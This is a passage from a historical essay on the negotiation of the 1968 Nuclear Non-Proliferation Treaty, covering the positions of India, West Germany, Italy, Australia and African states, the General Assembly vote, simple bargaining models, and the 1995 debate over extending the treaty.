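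Many non-aligned states also wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had proposed a pledge that covered only countries with no nuclear weapons on their soil, which excluded West Germany. The American formula covered any treaty member not taking part in an attack assisted by a nuclear power. In February 1968 the diplomat Yuli Vorontsov explained that the Soviet military would not give up the right to threaten West Germany while American nuclear weapons were there. The two governments then dropped the pledge.

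The Security Council adopted what was left as resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, by ten votes to none, with India, Pakistan, France, Brazil and Algeria abstaining. A Swedish delegate said of the draft that the mountain had laboured and brought forth a mouse. The resolution recognises that the Council would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons, and it welcomes the intention of certain states to assist the victim. Only members of the NPT qualify for this assistance, which must also comply with the Charter, and the Charter lets any permanent member of the Council veto action. The Soviet Union already had a veto, and the government in Beijing gained one when it took over China's seat in 1971.

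By then Indian officials had lost interest in such assurances. In November 1967 Brajesh Mishra, India's deputy representative at the UN, said privately that events in Vietnam and the Middle East had shown them to be worthless. Two months later he hinted that India might like secret guarantees from the superpowers without signing the treaty, and that these might persuade India not to campaign against it.

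Other governments pressed India to join the treaty. In December 1967 the Canadian high commissioner told Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, that his parliament would probably demand a review of aid and nuclear cooperation if India stayed out. According to an American embassy report in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), she replied that "with China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines", she saw no alternative to keeping the option open.

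Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, opposed both building nuclear explosives and signing the treaty. In April 1968 he told an American official that he might reconsider signing if there were a freeze on the nuclear powers' forces, guarantees that covered threats as well as attacks, and equal rights to make peaceful nuclear explosives. Chester Bowles, the American ambassador, suggested that India sign but declare that it would leave if its main demands were not met within a reasonable time. Washington rejected this because other countries might attach similar conditions.

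The Indian cabinet's committee decided on 18 April not to sign the treaty as it stood. The American embassy thought the decision rested entirely on domestic politics, which fits poorly with what Gandhi had told the Canadians. Both explanations may be partly right, since fear of China influenced Indian politics. No government ever offered India a firm promise to defend it against China, so Hughes's forecast that India would probably join if it received satisfactory guarantees was never properly tested. In March 1968 Washington had wrongly forecast that India would sign once it found itself isolated.

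### West Germany, its allies and the inspectors

West Germany had less legal freedom to lose than the other three. In 1954 it had promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. That promise still allowed it to acquire them from someone else or take part in a shared force, and the Soviet Union had no claim under it. According to Hughes, Foreign Minister Gerhard Schröder said in July 1965 that his country would sign only as part of a deal that set up the MLF or an equivalent. Even then, it would make its promise to its allies and not to the whole world.

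The NPT included no fleet, and under it West Germany would make its promise to remain non-nuclear to all the treaty's parties. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a memorandum to French embassies, listed this internationalisation of West Germany's non-nuclear status among the main influences on French policy. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and the treaty's most powerful German opponent, agreed that the country should not have nuclear weapons, but objected that the treaty would give Moscow a permanent right to intervene in German affairs.

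Bonn therefore wanted to know exactly what the treaty would still allow. On 28 April 1967 Foster gave the chief Soviet delegate, Aleksei Roshchin, a set of American interpretations that the Germans had accepted:

- Allies could still receive missiles and aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons, but not bombs or warheads.
- They could consult and plan together on nuclear defence.
- The United States could keep its own weapons on their territory. If the allies decided to go to war, the treaty would no longer apply.
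- A united Europe that controlled its own defence and foreign policy could inherit British or French nuclear status.

Foster did not ask Roshchin to agree, and Roshchin said only that unilateral interpretations would not bind the Soviet Union. This let Moscow avoid endorsing arrangements it disliked but left the Germans worried that the Soviets would later read the treaty differently.

Inspections were harder to settle. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and France belonged to Euratom, a European organisation that already inspected their civilian plants. The Germans feared that the IAEA's inspectors, some of them from eastern Europe, would steal industrial secrets. The Italians thought nuclear investment might move to France, which would not sign the treaty and so would escape IAEA inspections. The Soviet Union refused to rely on Euratom because that meant letting NATO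 allies inspect one another. According to the IAEA, it would accept inspectors in its own allies' plants as long as West Germany accepted them too.

In March 1967 Washington proposed that the IAEA should check Euratom's system instead of replacing it. If the two organisations did not agree within three years on how to do this, IAEA inspections would apply automatically. The Euratom countries called this the "guillotine" and rejected it. Moscow rejected a softer version in April.

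On 1 September Roshchin offered a compromise, and in January 1968 the Soviet government accepted an American revision of it. Under the final Article III, inspections are only for checking that members keep their promises under the treaty. They follow nuclear material through the plants, and states may negotiate their agreements with the IAEA "individually or together with other States". The text does not mention Euratom, but the Americans stated publicly that an organisation like it could negotiate for its members. The IAEA would use existing records and inspections where possible, as long as it could satisfy itself that no material had gone into weapons.

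Washington also pointed out that a country could reject individual inspectors, and it offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection. These concessions answered the complaint about industrial spying better than the complaint about inferiority. German companies would face fewer duplicate inspections and could expect their American competitors to face some inspections too, but West Germany would be obliged to accept inspections that the United States accepted voluntarily.

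In February 1968 West Germany raised the further worry that it might lose American protection and still be unable to build a deterrent. Members could leave the North Atlantic Treaty from 1969, while the NPT would run for at least 25 years. West Germany asked President Johnson for a solemn declaration that American forces would stay ready to defend Europe. Eugene Rostow, the under secretary of state, replied that a fundamental change in NATO's guarantee would justify leaving the NPT. Johnson reaffirmed the alliance commitments when the NPT opened for signature. Later that month Schröder, by then defence minister, told Johnson that West Germany still had problems with the text, and Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written it.

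Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger's government never signed the treaty. Strauss's party might have left the coalition if the government had, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 made signing even harder. Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor in 1969, and his government signed it that year.

Hughes had correctly expected Bonn to resist and then follow the others. He had also expected it to use its signature as leverage for German reunification. Bonn gained nothing on reunification, though Washington agreed to declare that joining the NPT would not entitle East Germany to a place in the IAEA or at review conferences.

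### Italy's offer of a temporary renunciation

Italy was the only one of the four to propose a substitute for the treaty. Amintore Fanfani, its foreign minister, suggested the temporary renunciation on 29 July 1965, in case the negotiators could not produce a treaty within a reasonable time. His delegate, Francesco Cavalletti, submitted a draft on 14 September. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1965), Cavalletti described it as a way to gain time and not as an alternative to the treaty.

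Each country would make its own declaration renouncing nuclear weapons for a set period and accept IAEA or similar inspections. When the period ended, it would be free to drop the renunciation if it was not satisfied with progress on disarmament. Cavalletti left blank how long the renunciation would last and how many countries had to sign before it took effect. He expected the nuclear powers to use the time to stop producing fissile material and transfer some of their stocks to peaceful use.

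Fanfani's plan was popular at first. Sweden said it would consider joining if other non-nuclear states did, Nigeria promised its support, and Brazil, India and Mexico were interested. Rusk called the plan constructive. But in August 1965 it had no agreed treaty to compete with. Two years later, just before the superpowers submitted their common draft, Adrian Fisher of the American delegation regarded it as a "competitor" and hoped Rome was looking for a way to drop it.

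It is uncertain how much pressure the plan would have put on the nuclear powers, because a state's threat to resume its freedom to build a bomb works only if others believe it might build one. Hughes found that Italy had shown no interest in nuclear weapons of its own, so an Italian threat would not have worried Moscow or Washington much. A threat from India or West Germany might have, but those countries' neighbours would also have been the most alarmed when the period ran out.

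Hughes was right about Italy's lack of interest in a bomb but wrong to infer that it would readily support the treaty. Italian diplomats objected to the loss of equality. In September 1967 Roberto Gaja, a senior foreign ministry official, told the Americans that the Italian constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also believed that the Soviets aimed to destroy the European Community. Some in the foreign ministry thought that giving up the bomb for good would make Italians permanently second-class.

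That August, Fanfani had asked for a more practical return, under which the nuclear powers would sell nuclear material for peaceful use below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a UN fund for developing countries. Washington thought this too expensive. Italy settled for assurances that the treaty would allow a European enrichment plant and nuclear fuel for an Italian warship, and a statement by Foster that the duty to cooperate on peaceful uses included supplying material.

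In April 1968 the American embassy in Rome said that Italians viewed the treaty like taking castor oil, as good in principle but unpleasant in effect. The Chamber of Deputies backed the treaty overwhelmingly in July, and Italy signed it in January 1969.

### Twenty-five years, or three months' notice

Article X kept a weaker form of Fanfani's time limit. The superpowers' 1965 drafts had no end date, though they allowed a state to leave if its supreme interests were in danger. During the allied consultations, Italy and Japan suggested that members should also be able to leave if disarmament made no progress within five years. An American position paper published by the National Security Archive called an Italian version of the idea "most inadvisable" because it would in effect turn the NPT into a five-year treaty. Rusk told the Italian ambassador in February 1967 that Moscow would not accept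 it, and added that Italy seemed to be rejecting non-proliferation altogether.

Washington eventually accepted a 25-year term to satisfy Italy, West Germany and others. Its draft also gave each member an explicit right to leave after a conference at the end of that term. In January 1968 the Soviet Union agreed to the conference but removed that right. Fisher objected that leaving after 25 years would now depend on the will of the majority or on the ordinary withdrawal clause. Roshchin saw no need to mention withdrawal twice in one article, and the Soviet wording stayed.

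Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, describes the extension clause in Article X as a compromise backed by broad consensus, but it gave the allies less than they had wanted. Fanfani would have let each country decide for itself whether the nuclear powers had done enough. Under the clause, a majority of members decides whether to extend the treaty, either indefinitely or for fixed periods, and the decision binds the rest. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

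A state that disagreed could still use the ordinary withdrawal clause, which resembles one in the 1963 test ban treaty and lets each member judge its own supreme interests. The clause requires only three months' notice, but a state that had made no preparations could then need years to build a bomb (four or five, by the American estimate of 1963 for West Germany and India), and would have neither the bomb nor the treaty in the meantime. The clause was much more useful to a state that had prepared first, so it mattered what preparations the treaty would permit.

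### How close could Australia come?

On 6 April 1968 Australian Prime Minister John Gorton told Rusk in Canberra that he did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years when nobody could know what would happen in the region. Australia, unlike India, already had a defence treaty with the United States, but Gorton doubted that it could rely on the Americans if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. Rusk reported that Gorton "sounded almost like De Gaulle".

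Rusk sent four American experts, who found that officials at Australia's atomic energy commission were confident they could make a weapon and wanted to be able to do so at very short notice. The Australians wanted to know how far they could go under the treaty, so they would not be behind if India or Japan suddenly left it. The answer depended on what the ban on "manufacture" in Article II covered, and the treaty does not define the word.

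The Americans replied in a note of 11 May, which the U.S. Department of State history reproduces. They declined to define manufacture fully but said what would count as evidence of it. Building an experimental or prototype device would be manufacture, as would making parts usable only in a nuclear explosive. Uranium enrichment, stockpiles of fissile material for a peaceful programme, and research on plutonium metal for reactors would be acceptable under inspection. Facts showing that a country intended to acquire a bomb would count against it, and inspections alone would not prove its innocence.

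Australia, which had uranium to export, also asked that inspectors leave its mines alone. The Americans said that the IAEA's rules already excluded mines. But they persuaded the Australians not to press for a public definition of "manufacture" in the General Assembly, where doing so might have reopened the compromise on inspections. The United States put its interpretation of the term on record later, at the Senate's hearings on the treaty.

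Gorton announced on 24 April that Australia supported the treaty in principle but needed a "complete and satisfactory guarantee against nuclear attack". Washington was alarmed that a close ally was asking for assurances meant for non-aligned states. Australia's foreign ministry explained that nobody had cleared the statement and that guarantees were not an issue. Australia signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1973, after the Labor Party, which feared attack less, had come to power.

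Richard Rosecrance, a political scientist working for the State Department's planners, saw the weakness that the Australians had been exploring. In a May 1968 paper, he warned that a member could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", meaning it could assemble and explode a bomb soon after leaving the treaty. It could stockpile fissile material, test implosion designs with ordinary explosives and develop reactors for warships. He thought the United States could do little to stop this directly, and that its best protection was to keep its forces and alliances abroad, since a large withdrawal might lead Japan, Australia and others to build weapons quickly.

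Signing therefore required Australia to give up only the last steps toward a bomb and to let inspectors watch the earlier ones. This made the treaty easier to join, but it also made other countries' membership less reassuring.

### Why a state might refuse a treaty it wanted

In the invented example near the start, a government gave 5 points to a world in which everyone signed and 6 to one in which the others signed but it kept its option to build a bomb. Now suppose there are only two neighbours, each able to build a bomb. The table gives one neighbour's score for each outcome, and the other's follow the same pattern.

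| | Other signs | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs** | 5 | 0 |
| **Stays out** | 6 | 2 |

Each state does better by staying out whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the other signs, and 2 instead of 0 if the other stays out. If both reason this way, they get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 5 they could have had by signing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state that hopes to keep its option while the other signs is a free rider, because it benefits from its neighbour's restraint without offering any of its own.

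Suppose a state that stays out also loses foreign aid or reactor fuel, so that its score for staying out while the other signs falls from 6 to 4. It now prefers to do whatever the other does. If *q* is the chance that the other signs, signing is worth 5*q* and staying out is worth 2 + 2*q*, so signing is better only when *q* is above two-thirds. Two states that both want the treaty may still fail to get it because neither trusts the other enough. A guarantee good enough to raise the score for signing alone from 0 to 3 solves this, because signing is then better whatever the other does.

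Israel was the clearest case of a state that wanted restraint from its neighbours and freedom for itself. Rusk told its foreign minister that by signing, Israel would lose only a "questionable deterrent". But Yitzhak Rabin, the ambassador in Washington, did not want Israel to reassure its Arab neighbours about the bomb, because he thought their uncertainty would help it in peace negotiations. Hughes had thought that certainty about each other might be enough to make both Egypt and Israel sign, but Egypt signed on the first day and Israel still stayed out.

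Japanese diplomats told the Americans in April 1968 that Pakistan would definitely not sign unless India did. India does not fit the free-rider description very well. China was going to keep its bomb whatever India did, so India had to compare signing alone, worth 0 in the table, with staying out, worth 2. A reliable guarantee could have changed that comparison, but more signatures from other countries could not. India hoped to benefit from Pakistan's restraint, but China was offering no restraint for India to match.

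Cavalletti had foreseen the difficulty in 1965. He told the committee that a country might want to sign only if it was quite sure that a certain other country would sign too, and the two might not be on speaking terms. He thought no fixed procedure could solve this, and offered Italy's help as a go-between.

By January 1968 Italy wanted a fixed procedure after all. It proposed that the treaty take effect only after 80 ratifications, including those of the ten countries with the most nuclear power capacity. No important industrial state would then have been bound before its competitors. But any of the ten could have blocked the treaty for everyone, and the Americans thought India, Israel, West Germany and South Africa might be among them. They also pointed out that the 1963 test ban had taken nine months to collect 30 ratifications and two and a half years to collect 80. They kept the figure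 at 40, from any countries.

This allowed the treaty to start without the states that had the most to give up. Henry Owen, the head of the State Department's planning council, had already advised Rusk that India's absence would not be fatal and that Washington might as well accept it gracefully. The hesitant allies then waited for one another to ratify. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified on the same day, 2 May 1975, more than five years after the treaty came into force.

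## The choice put to the General Assembly in 1968

On 24 April 1968 the UN General Assembly reconvened in New York to consider the treaty. Until then the superpowers had mostly dealt with hesitant governments one at a time. Now they faced 124 member states, most of which had taken no part in the negotiations. The Geneva committee had not endorsed the text, and the co-chairmen could not persuade the other members to include it in the committee's report, so they attached it as an annex.

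The two governments could open a treaty for signature without the Assembly's permission, but they wanted a large majority because it would make signing easier for other governments and staying out harder. They also wanted a quick vote, and argued that the alternative to this text was a long delay or no treaty at all.

### Who set the timetable

In late 1967, 21 governments proposed that the countries without nuclear weapons hold their own conference from 11 March to 10 April 1968 to discuss security guarantees, peaceful nuclear energy and related measures. Those countries could then have agreed on their demands before the Assembly debated the treaty. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the American and Soviet delegates tried and failed to stop this plan, then agreed to support it if the sponsors moved the conference to August, after the Assembly's debate.

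The Johnson administration wanted the treaty open for signature before the conference could make demands that the superpowers would have to refuse. Johnson also hoped the Senate would approve it before the election campaign.

The Soviet leadership had similar aims. Its secret *Directives for the USSR Delegation at the Continuing XXII Session* (1968), dated 4 May, ordered diplomats to oppose any attempt to send the text back to Geneva or to wait for the non-nuclear conference. The leadership preferred to hold the debate in the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, partly because the committee's Egyptian chairman favoured the treaty. That March, its *Memo to Soviet Ambassadors to Notify Heads of State* (1968) had told ambassadors to explain the Soviet position to heads of state and foreign ministers.

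Soviet diplomats were pressing other governments to decide within weeks, but Roshchin told Foster privately that the Soviet Union would put off its own final ratification until West Germany had ratified. Moscow was therefore prepared to let the treaty's start depend on West Germany. It eventually agreed to ratify on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed.

### What delay was supposed to cost

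Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, warned that members had different ideas of a perfect treaty and would get nowhere if they all insisted on them, because "there is no perfection in this world". His words appear in the published copy of *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a French foreign ministry note of 10 July 1968 on the debate. By his reasoning, 124 governments might never have agreed on which amendments to accept, even if every one would have improved the treaty. American officials made the same point to US embassies in Latin America on 10 May, writing that considering any amendments could lead to many more.

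Fakhreddine of Sudan gave a fuller account of the danger on 29 May, at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968). He would have preferred a treaty that limited the nuclear powers' production of weapons and included a promise not to use them against countries that had none. But he counted seven countries that could build a bomb fairly soon, and another 36 with nuclear power or research reactors. He thought that few of the 36 could afford a weapons programme, but that many might attempt one anyway if nothing restrained them, and that each decision to do so would provoke others. He concluded that if delegates delayed the treaty's adoption, "we may have nothing at all".

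He pointed out that African leaders had declared in 1964 that they were ready to renounce nuclear weapons, and that some enthusiasts had since become less keen because the arms race continued. He therefore predicted that the treaty would have visibly fewer supporters within a year if it did not take effect in 1968. It did not take effect until March 1970, and by then Italy, West Germany, Japan and Australia had all signed. His forecast was wrong, though a delay might have done more damage if it had come before governments settled on a text.

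Rossides of Cyprus spoke next and said he would take the treaty if the only alternative was indefinite postponement. He did not accept that these were the only options, and suggested that Article VI name the test ban and other measures that governments had already discussed at length. He also cited the law professor Arthur Larson, who argued that the main exchange in the treaty was among the non-nuclear states, with each giving up the bomb in return for some assurance about its neighbours. A country like Cyprus, which had no prospect of building a bomb, gained that assurance without any sacrifice.

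In November, when the treaty was already open for signature, the Soviet delegate, Roshchin, asked at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1624th Meeting* (1968) how "five or ten more nuclear Powers" would affect the security of states. That would have made 10 to 15 in all, fewer than Kennedy's upper figures, but Roshchin named no countries and gave no date. He argued that local wars would be more likely to turn nuclear, that accidents would become more common, and that developing countries would be worst off because most of them could not build a deterrent of their own. This was a good reason for a poor country to want the treaty, but it did not show that the country would lose the treaty by asking for better terms.

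### India's instructions

M. A. Husain presented India's case to the First Committee on 14 May (Husain 2020, *Text of the Statement by Ambassador M.A. Husain of India*, reprinted in *Strategic Analysis*). French diplomats recorded that India accepted the principle of non-proliferation but called the draft insufficient and wanted a new study of the whole question.

*Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers* (Husain, 1968) sets out the instructions that senior officials in New Delhi agreed on in April 1968. India would vote for any improvements to the treaty that other countries proposed, then explain that they did not go far enough for it to sign. Its delegate was to mention the Chinese nuclear threat without overplaying it, and did not need to mention Pakistan. He was to ask for equal inspections for all countries, but not so insistently as to embarrass the Soviet Union. India would not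 lead a move to postpone the treaty, but could join one if the African and Asian states favoured it.

India was therefore asking for changes that its officials did not expect to persuade it to sign. The superpowers had little reason to make concessions to India if it was going to refuse anyway, but the same concessions might have led other governments to sign sooner or more willingly.

### France stays out without opposing

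France took no part in the committee's debate. On 12 June its ambassador, Armand Bérard, told the full Assembly that the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament and that France would not sign the treaty. He added that France, like other states, did not want nuclear weapons to spread and would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it". In April the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs had objected more sharply in private, writing that the treaty would "legalize discrimination between States".

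France abstained, but it could also have vetoed the companion resolution on security guarantees in the Security Council, an option the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1968) considered in a note of 29 March. A veto might have defeated the treaty as well, but officials saw a drawback in defeating a project whose aim most non-nuclear delegations supported. France later let the resolution pass.

Bérard's argument would have been stronger from a country that was not building up its own arsenal. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy, had conceded something like this in February 1967. According to a summary that accompanies the French note of July 1968, he called French opposition to the treaty an after-the-fact justification of France's bomb. He still advised against signing, and recommended the unilateral promise that Bérard later gave. France gave up little by making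 that promise, since the treaty would not have limited its arsenal even if it had signed.

### The African states and South West Africa

The superpowers met the most resistance from the states of sub-Saharan Africa, which they had not expected to oppose them. Almost all of these states except Nigeria asked to postpone the discussion until after the non-nuclear conference. French diplomats attributed this to anger over South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa still ruled even though the General Assembly had ended its mandate there in 1966. African governments thought the great powers had done too little about it.

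Ghana, Kenya and others also objected to the treaty. They thought its security guarantees were weak, and they resented American pressure to endorse a treaty that South Africa, which was close to being able to build a bomb, was not prepared to sign. The Americans replied that African support would make it harder for South Africa to keep refusing. They also sent experts to South Africa, whose government agreed to vote for the resolution but not to sign the treaty. South Africa later built bombs and did not join the treaty until 1991.

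Nigeria, which was fighting a civil war, decided that the treaty was the best obtainable and that African states should sign it to keep the continent free of nuclear weapons. Thirteen more African states, including Ghana and Kenya, eventually came to support the resolution, while 12 still abstained. On the day of the final vote, the Assembly also passed a resolution on South West Africa by 96 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions, according to the United Nations list of that session's resolutions. The timing alone does not prove that anyone traded one vote for the other.

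### From 60 votes to 95

The superpowers' first draft resolution, of 1 May, asked the Assembly to endorse the treaty. By 3 May it had 29 sponsors, but none from Latin America and only two from sub-Saharan Africa. On 13 May the American and Soviet delegations counted only 60 to 80 likely supporters. Two days later they decided to make what they called "cosmetic changes" to the resolution and the treaty.

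Mexico had drafted most of the amendments under discussion. The American ambassador in Mexico City warned that they might be divisive, and when Adrian Fisher argued against them in New York, the Chilean delegate accused him of making "arguments of authority". Mexico refused to withdraw the amendments, but agreed to discuss them privately with the co-chairmen instead of submitting them formally. The superpowers could then accept the ones they liked without the Assembly voting on the rest.

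Goldberg and Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, agreed on the changes on 23 May and revised the treaty on 31 May.

| Subject | What other governments wanted | What the final text contained |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Mexico: a reference to the UN Charter's rules | A new paragraph in the preamble |
| Disarmament, in the preamble | Yugoslavia: stronger wording | An added intention to take effective measures towards nuclear disarmament |
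| Disarmament, in Article VI | Romania and others: firmer duties | No change from the March draft |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | Mexico: wider cooperation; Italy: assured supplies | Sharing of equipment and materials as well as information, with attention to developing regions |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico: a stronger international role | An international body to arrange them, with talks to begin soon after the treaty took effect |
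| Security guarantees | Romania: a new article | Nothing |

In 1968, several governments hoped to dig canals or harbours with nuclear devices. Article V promised non-nuclear members the benefits of such peaceful explosions at low cost, while the nuclear powers kept control of the devices. Interest in these projects later faded, and the article has had little practical effect. The change to Article IV mattered more, because developing countries have used its promise of equipment and materials ever since to argue against restrictions on nuclear exports.

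The co-chairmen also softened the resolution. Max Jakobson of Finland explained on 29 May that the Assembly would now commend the treaty instead of endorsing it. The resolution also expressed the conviction that members would be able to acquire nuclear material and equipment for peaceful use, and asked the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations. Italy and 13 Latin American countries then became sponsors. French diplomats thought the concessions were "more apparent than real" and gave governments under heavy American and Soviet pressure a pretext to change sides.

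The First Committee approved the resolution on 10 June by 92 votes to 4, with 22 abstentions. Two days later the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 2373 (XXII) by 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions. The three additional votes in favour came from Chad, which had abstained in committee, and from Cameroon and Costa Rica, which had missed the committee vote.

Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. American officials blamed Chinese influence, and French diplomats noted that Tanzania and Zambia had just signed an economic agreement with China. But Zambia bordered South West Africa, so it had its own reason to be angry with the great powers.

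Eleven of the 21 abstainers were in sub-Saharan Africa. The others were France, India, Brazil, Argentina, Burma, Spain, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Mauritania. Three of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee (Brazil, Burma and India) declined to recommend the treaty they had discussed there.

Countries could vote for the resolution without committing to sign the treaty. The National Security Archive points out that the 95 that voted for it included Israel, Taiwan and South Korea, which all built nuclear weapons or moved in that direction. By 10 July, 62 countries had signed the treaty, but French diplomats observed that none of the non-nuclear signatories could have made a bomb quickly.

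### Was it this treaty or none?

A government that believes it must choose between one text and nothing will accept any text that is better than nothing. In the invented example near the start, the treaty was worth 5 to a government and its collapse was worth 0. That government would also have signed a treaty worth 1, so its signature cannot show that a treaty worth 6 was impossible to get.

Suppose a state wants an amendment that would raise the treaty's value to it from 5 to 6, and that a collapsed treaty is worth 0. If the state asks for the amendment, the sponsors agree with probability *a*, the treaty collapses with probability *r*, and otherwise the text is unchanged. Asking is then worth 6*a* + 5(1 − *a* − *r*) = 5 + *a* − 5*r*, which is more than 5 only if *a* is more than five times *r*. If the risk of collapse is 10 per cent, the amendment needs a chance of success above 50 per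 cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, a chance above 5 per cent is enough.

Goldberg's warning and the Soviet talk of delay were in effect claims that *r* was high. Other governments could not easily check these claims, because only the two superpowers knew what each had told the other in private. Both superpowers also had a motive to exaggerate the risk.

On several points, the co-chairmen exaggerated the danger of changing the draft. In February and March they had rejected an Italian amendment on supplies of nuclear material as unnecessary, but in May they put similar assurances into the resolution and widened Article IV. American diplomats discouraged Yugoslavia's wording on disarmament, then accepted part of it. The Mexican amendments did not lead to a flood of others, and the two governments settled the changes in about a week. The Soviet delegation's instructions of 4 May had already allowed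 it to accept, with Moscow's approval, additions that would attract more support without changing the substance.

The text had changed far more over the previous year. In August 1967 the State Department told governments in its *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) that a treaty of unlimited duration would inspire confidence. By January the superpowers had accepted a 25-year term and added articles on disarmament and peaceful explosions. Governments that asked for changes in Geneva generally got more than those that waited until the Assembly met in New York.

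But the risk of collapse was real. Even the harmless-looking paragraph about the UN Charter upset West Germany, because the Charter contains two articles about former enemy states. It asked for different wording, the Soviet delegates objected, and the Americans dropped the matter to avoid delay. A similar quarrel over inspections or Articles I and II could have reopened compromises that had taken more than a year to reach.

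The superpowers were also much less flexible about disarmament. In May the Soviet Union proposed that Article VI include a duty to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear weapons, as Romania wanted, but the United States refused to separate such a ban from general disarmament. The United States proposed that the article mention limiting and reducing strategic missiles. The Soviets refused, although they had spoken favourably of the idea during the debate.

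On 1 July, when the treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that the American and Soviet governments had agreed to begin talks on strategic missiles and missile defences. He had suggested in early May that they announce the talks jointly at the Assembly, but the Soviets were slow to reply. A mention of missile limits in Article VI was therefore nearly achievable. It would have given other members a specific promise to cite at review conferences, though it would not have obliged either superpower to give up any missiles.

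The claim that governments had to choose between this treaty and none was therefore wrong about much of the wording. It was more accurate about binding limits on existing arsenals, because neither superpower would accept even the other's version of a duty to negotiate. Governments that wanted such limits could have refused to vote for the resolution, but the superpowers could have opened the treaty for signature without their support.

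### The Conference of Non-Nuclear-Weapon States

The postponed conference opened in Geneva on 29 August 1968, about a week after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The treaty already had more than 60 signatures, so delegates could no longer bargain over its text. But several important countries had not yet signed. Italy and Japan had indicated they would wait for the conference, and West Germany was counting on it as a reason to delay a decision. The conference gave such governments time and another chance to press for what they had not obtained in New York.

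Its agenda covered most of the issues the treaty had left unsettled, including security guarantees, inspections, nuclear-free zones, disarmament and the membership of the IAEA's board of governors. The UN secretariat had prepared background papers on several of these subjects, according to UNODA's document list, and Mexico submitted a proposal to benefit countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. Yugoslavia had waited for this meeting to request pledges not to use nuclear weapons, but the conference did not obtain them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first gave individual pledges of that kind in 1978, each with its own conditions.

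Delegates agreed on more ambitious proposals for peaceful nuclear energy. They recommended a research programme in nuclear technology and another to use nuclear energy in development projects, both within the UN Development Programme and financed mainly by the nuclear powers. They also asked those powers to commit to supplying a fund of nuclear material for non-nuclear states, especially developing ones. If the nuclear powers had agreed, the non-nuclear states would have received a more definite return than Article IV's general promise of cooperation.

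Roshchin rejected these proposals at the UN General Assembly in November. He said the IAEA already had a fund of nuclear material large enough to meet requests, so a second one would be senseless. He also objected that the programmes would help countries that had not joined the treaty as much as those that had, even though only treaty members had to accept its inspections. The objection was reasonable because equal benefits for outsiders would have removed one incentive to sign.

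He also complained that the conference had drawn up expensive obligations for the nuclear powers without letting them take part as equals. Many non-nuclear governments had made a similar complaint about the treaty. Each could refuse to sign it, just as the nuclear powers could now decline to pay. But the conference had no way to penalize the nuclear powers for refusing, whereas the superpowers could press non-nuclear governments to sign by offering or withholding aid, reactor fuel and military protection.

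## Later disputes over keeping or replacing the treaty

In 1968 a non-nuclear state could only sign the treaty or refuse it. These states had more to bargain with in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended and its members had to decide how long to extend it. The comparison with other arrangements came up again in 2017, when most governments adopted a separate ban on nuclear weapons, and in 2026, when the NPT's review conference failed for the third time in a row.

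### How long should the treaty last?

Article X let a majority of members extend the treaty indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". The treaty had almost 180 members by the time they had to decide, so a decision needed about 90 votes. Nobody had worked out what successive periods would mean in practice, and in September 1994 the chairman of a preparatory meeting asked South Africa for a legal analysis.

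Jean du Preez, who handled the treaty at South Africa's foreign ministry, lists five options that his colleague Peter Goosen presented to Deputy President Thabo Mbeki in April 1995 (*South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, 2026).

| Option | What happens when a period ends |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | There is no period to end |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends |
| Successive periods, renewed automatically | The treaty continues unless the members decide otherwise |
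| Successive periods, renewed by vote | The treaty ends unless the members vote to continue |
| Successive periods with conditions | Review conferences set and check conditions, such as progress on disarmament |

The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions. Canada submitted a proposal for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 members, and eight more joined later, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Indonesia and 13 others wanted to extend the treaty for successive 25-year periods. Malaysia, one of this group, argued that the treaty would then last indefinitely in practice, while its members would keep a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers' conduct. Egypt would not accept permanent obligations while Israel had none.

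The options differed most in what would happen if the members could not agree. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that every renewal vote had a 95 per cent chance of passing. A treaty with 25-year periods would need three votes to last a century and would have about an 86 per cent chance of doing so. South Africa's foreign ministry first considered 15-year periods, which would have required six votes and lowered the chance to about 74 per cent.

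### Lapse as a threat

Article X did not allow the members to end the treaty in 1995, but supporters of permanence argued that any other option might end it later. In February Colin Powell, the retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to President Nelson Mandela that "history will not be kind to us" if the members failed to make the treaty permanent. South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told the conference in April that ending the treaty, whether through conditions or a single fixed period, was "not an acceptable option". Nzo had preferred a limited extension until Mbeki decided that the treaty was too important to risk.

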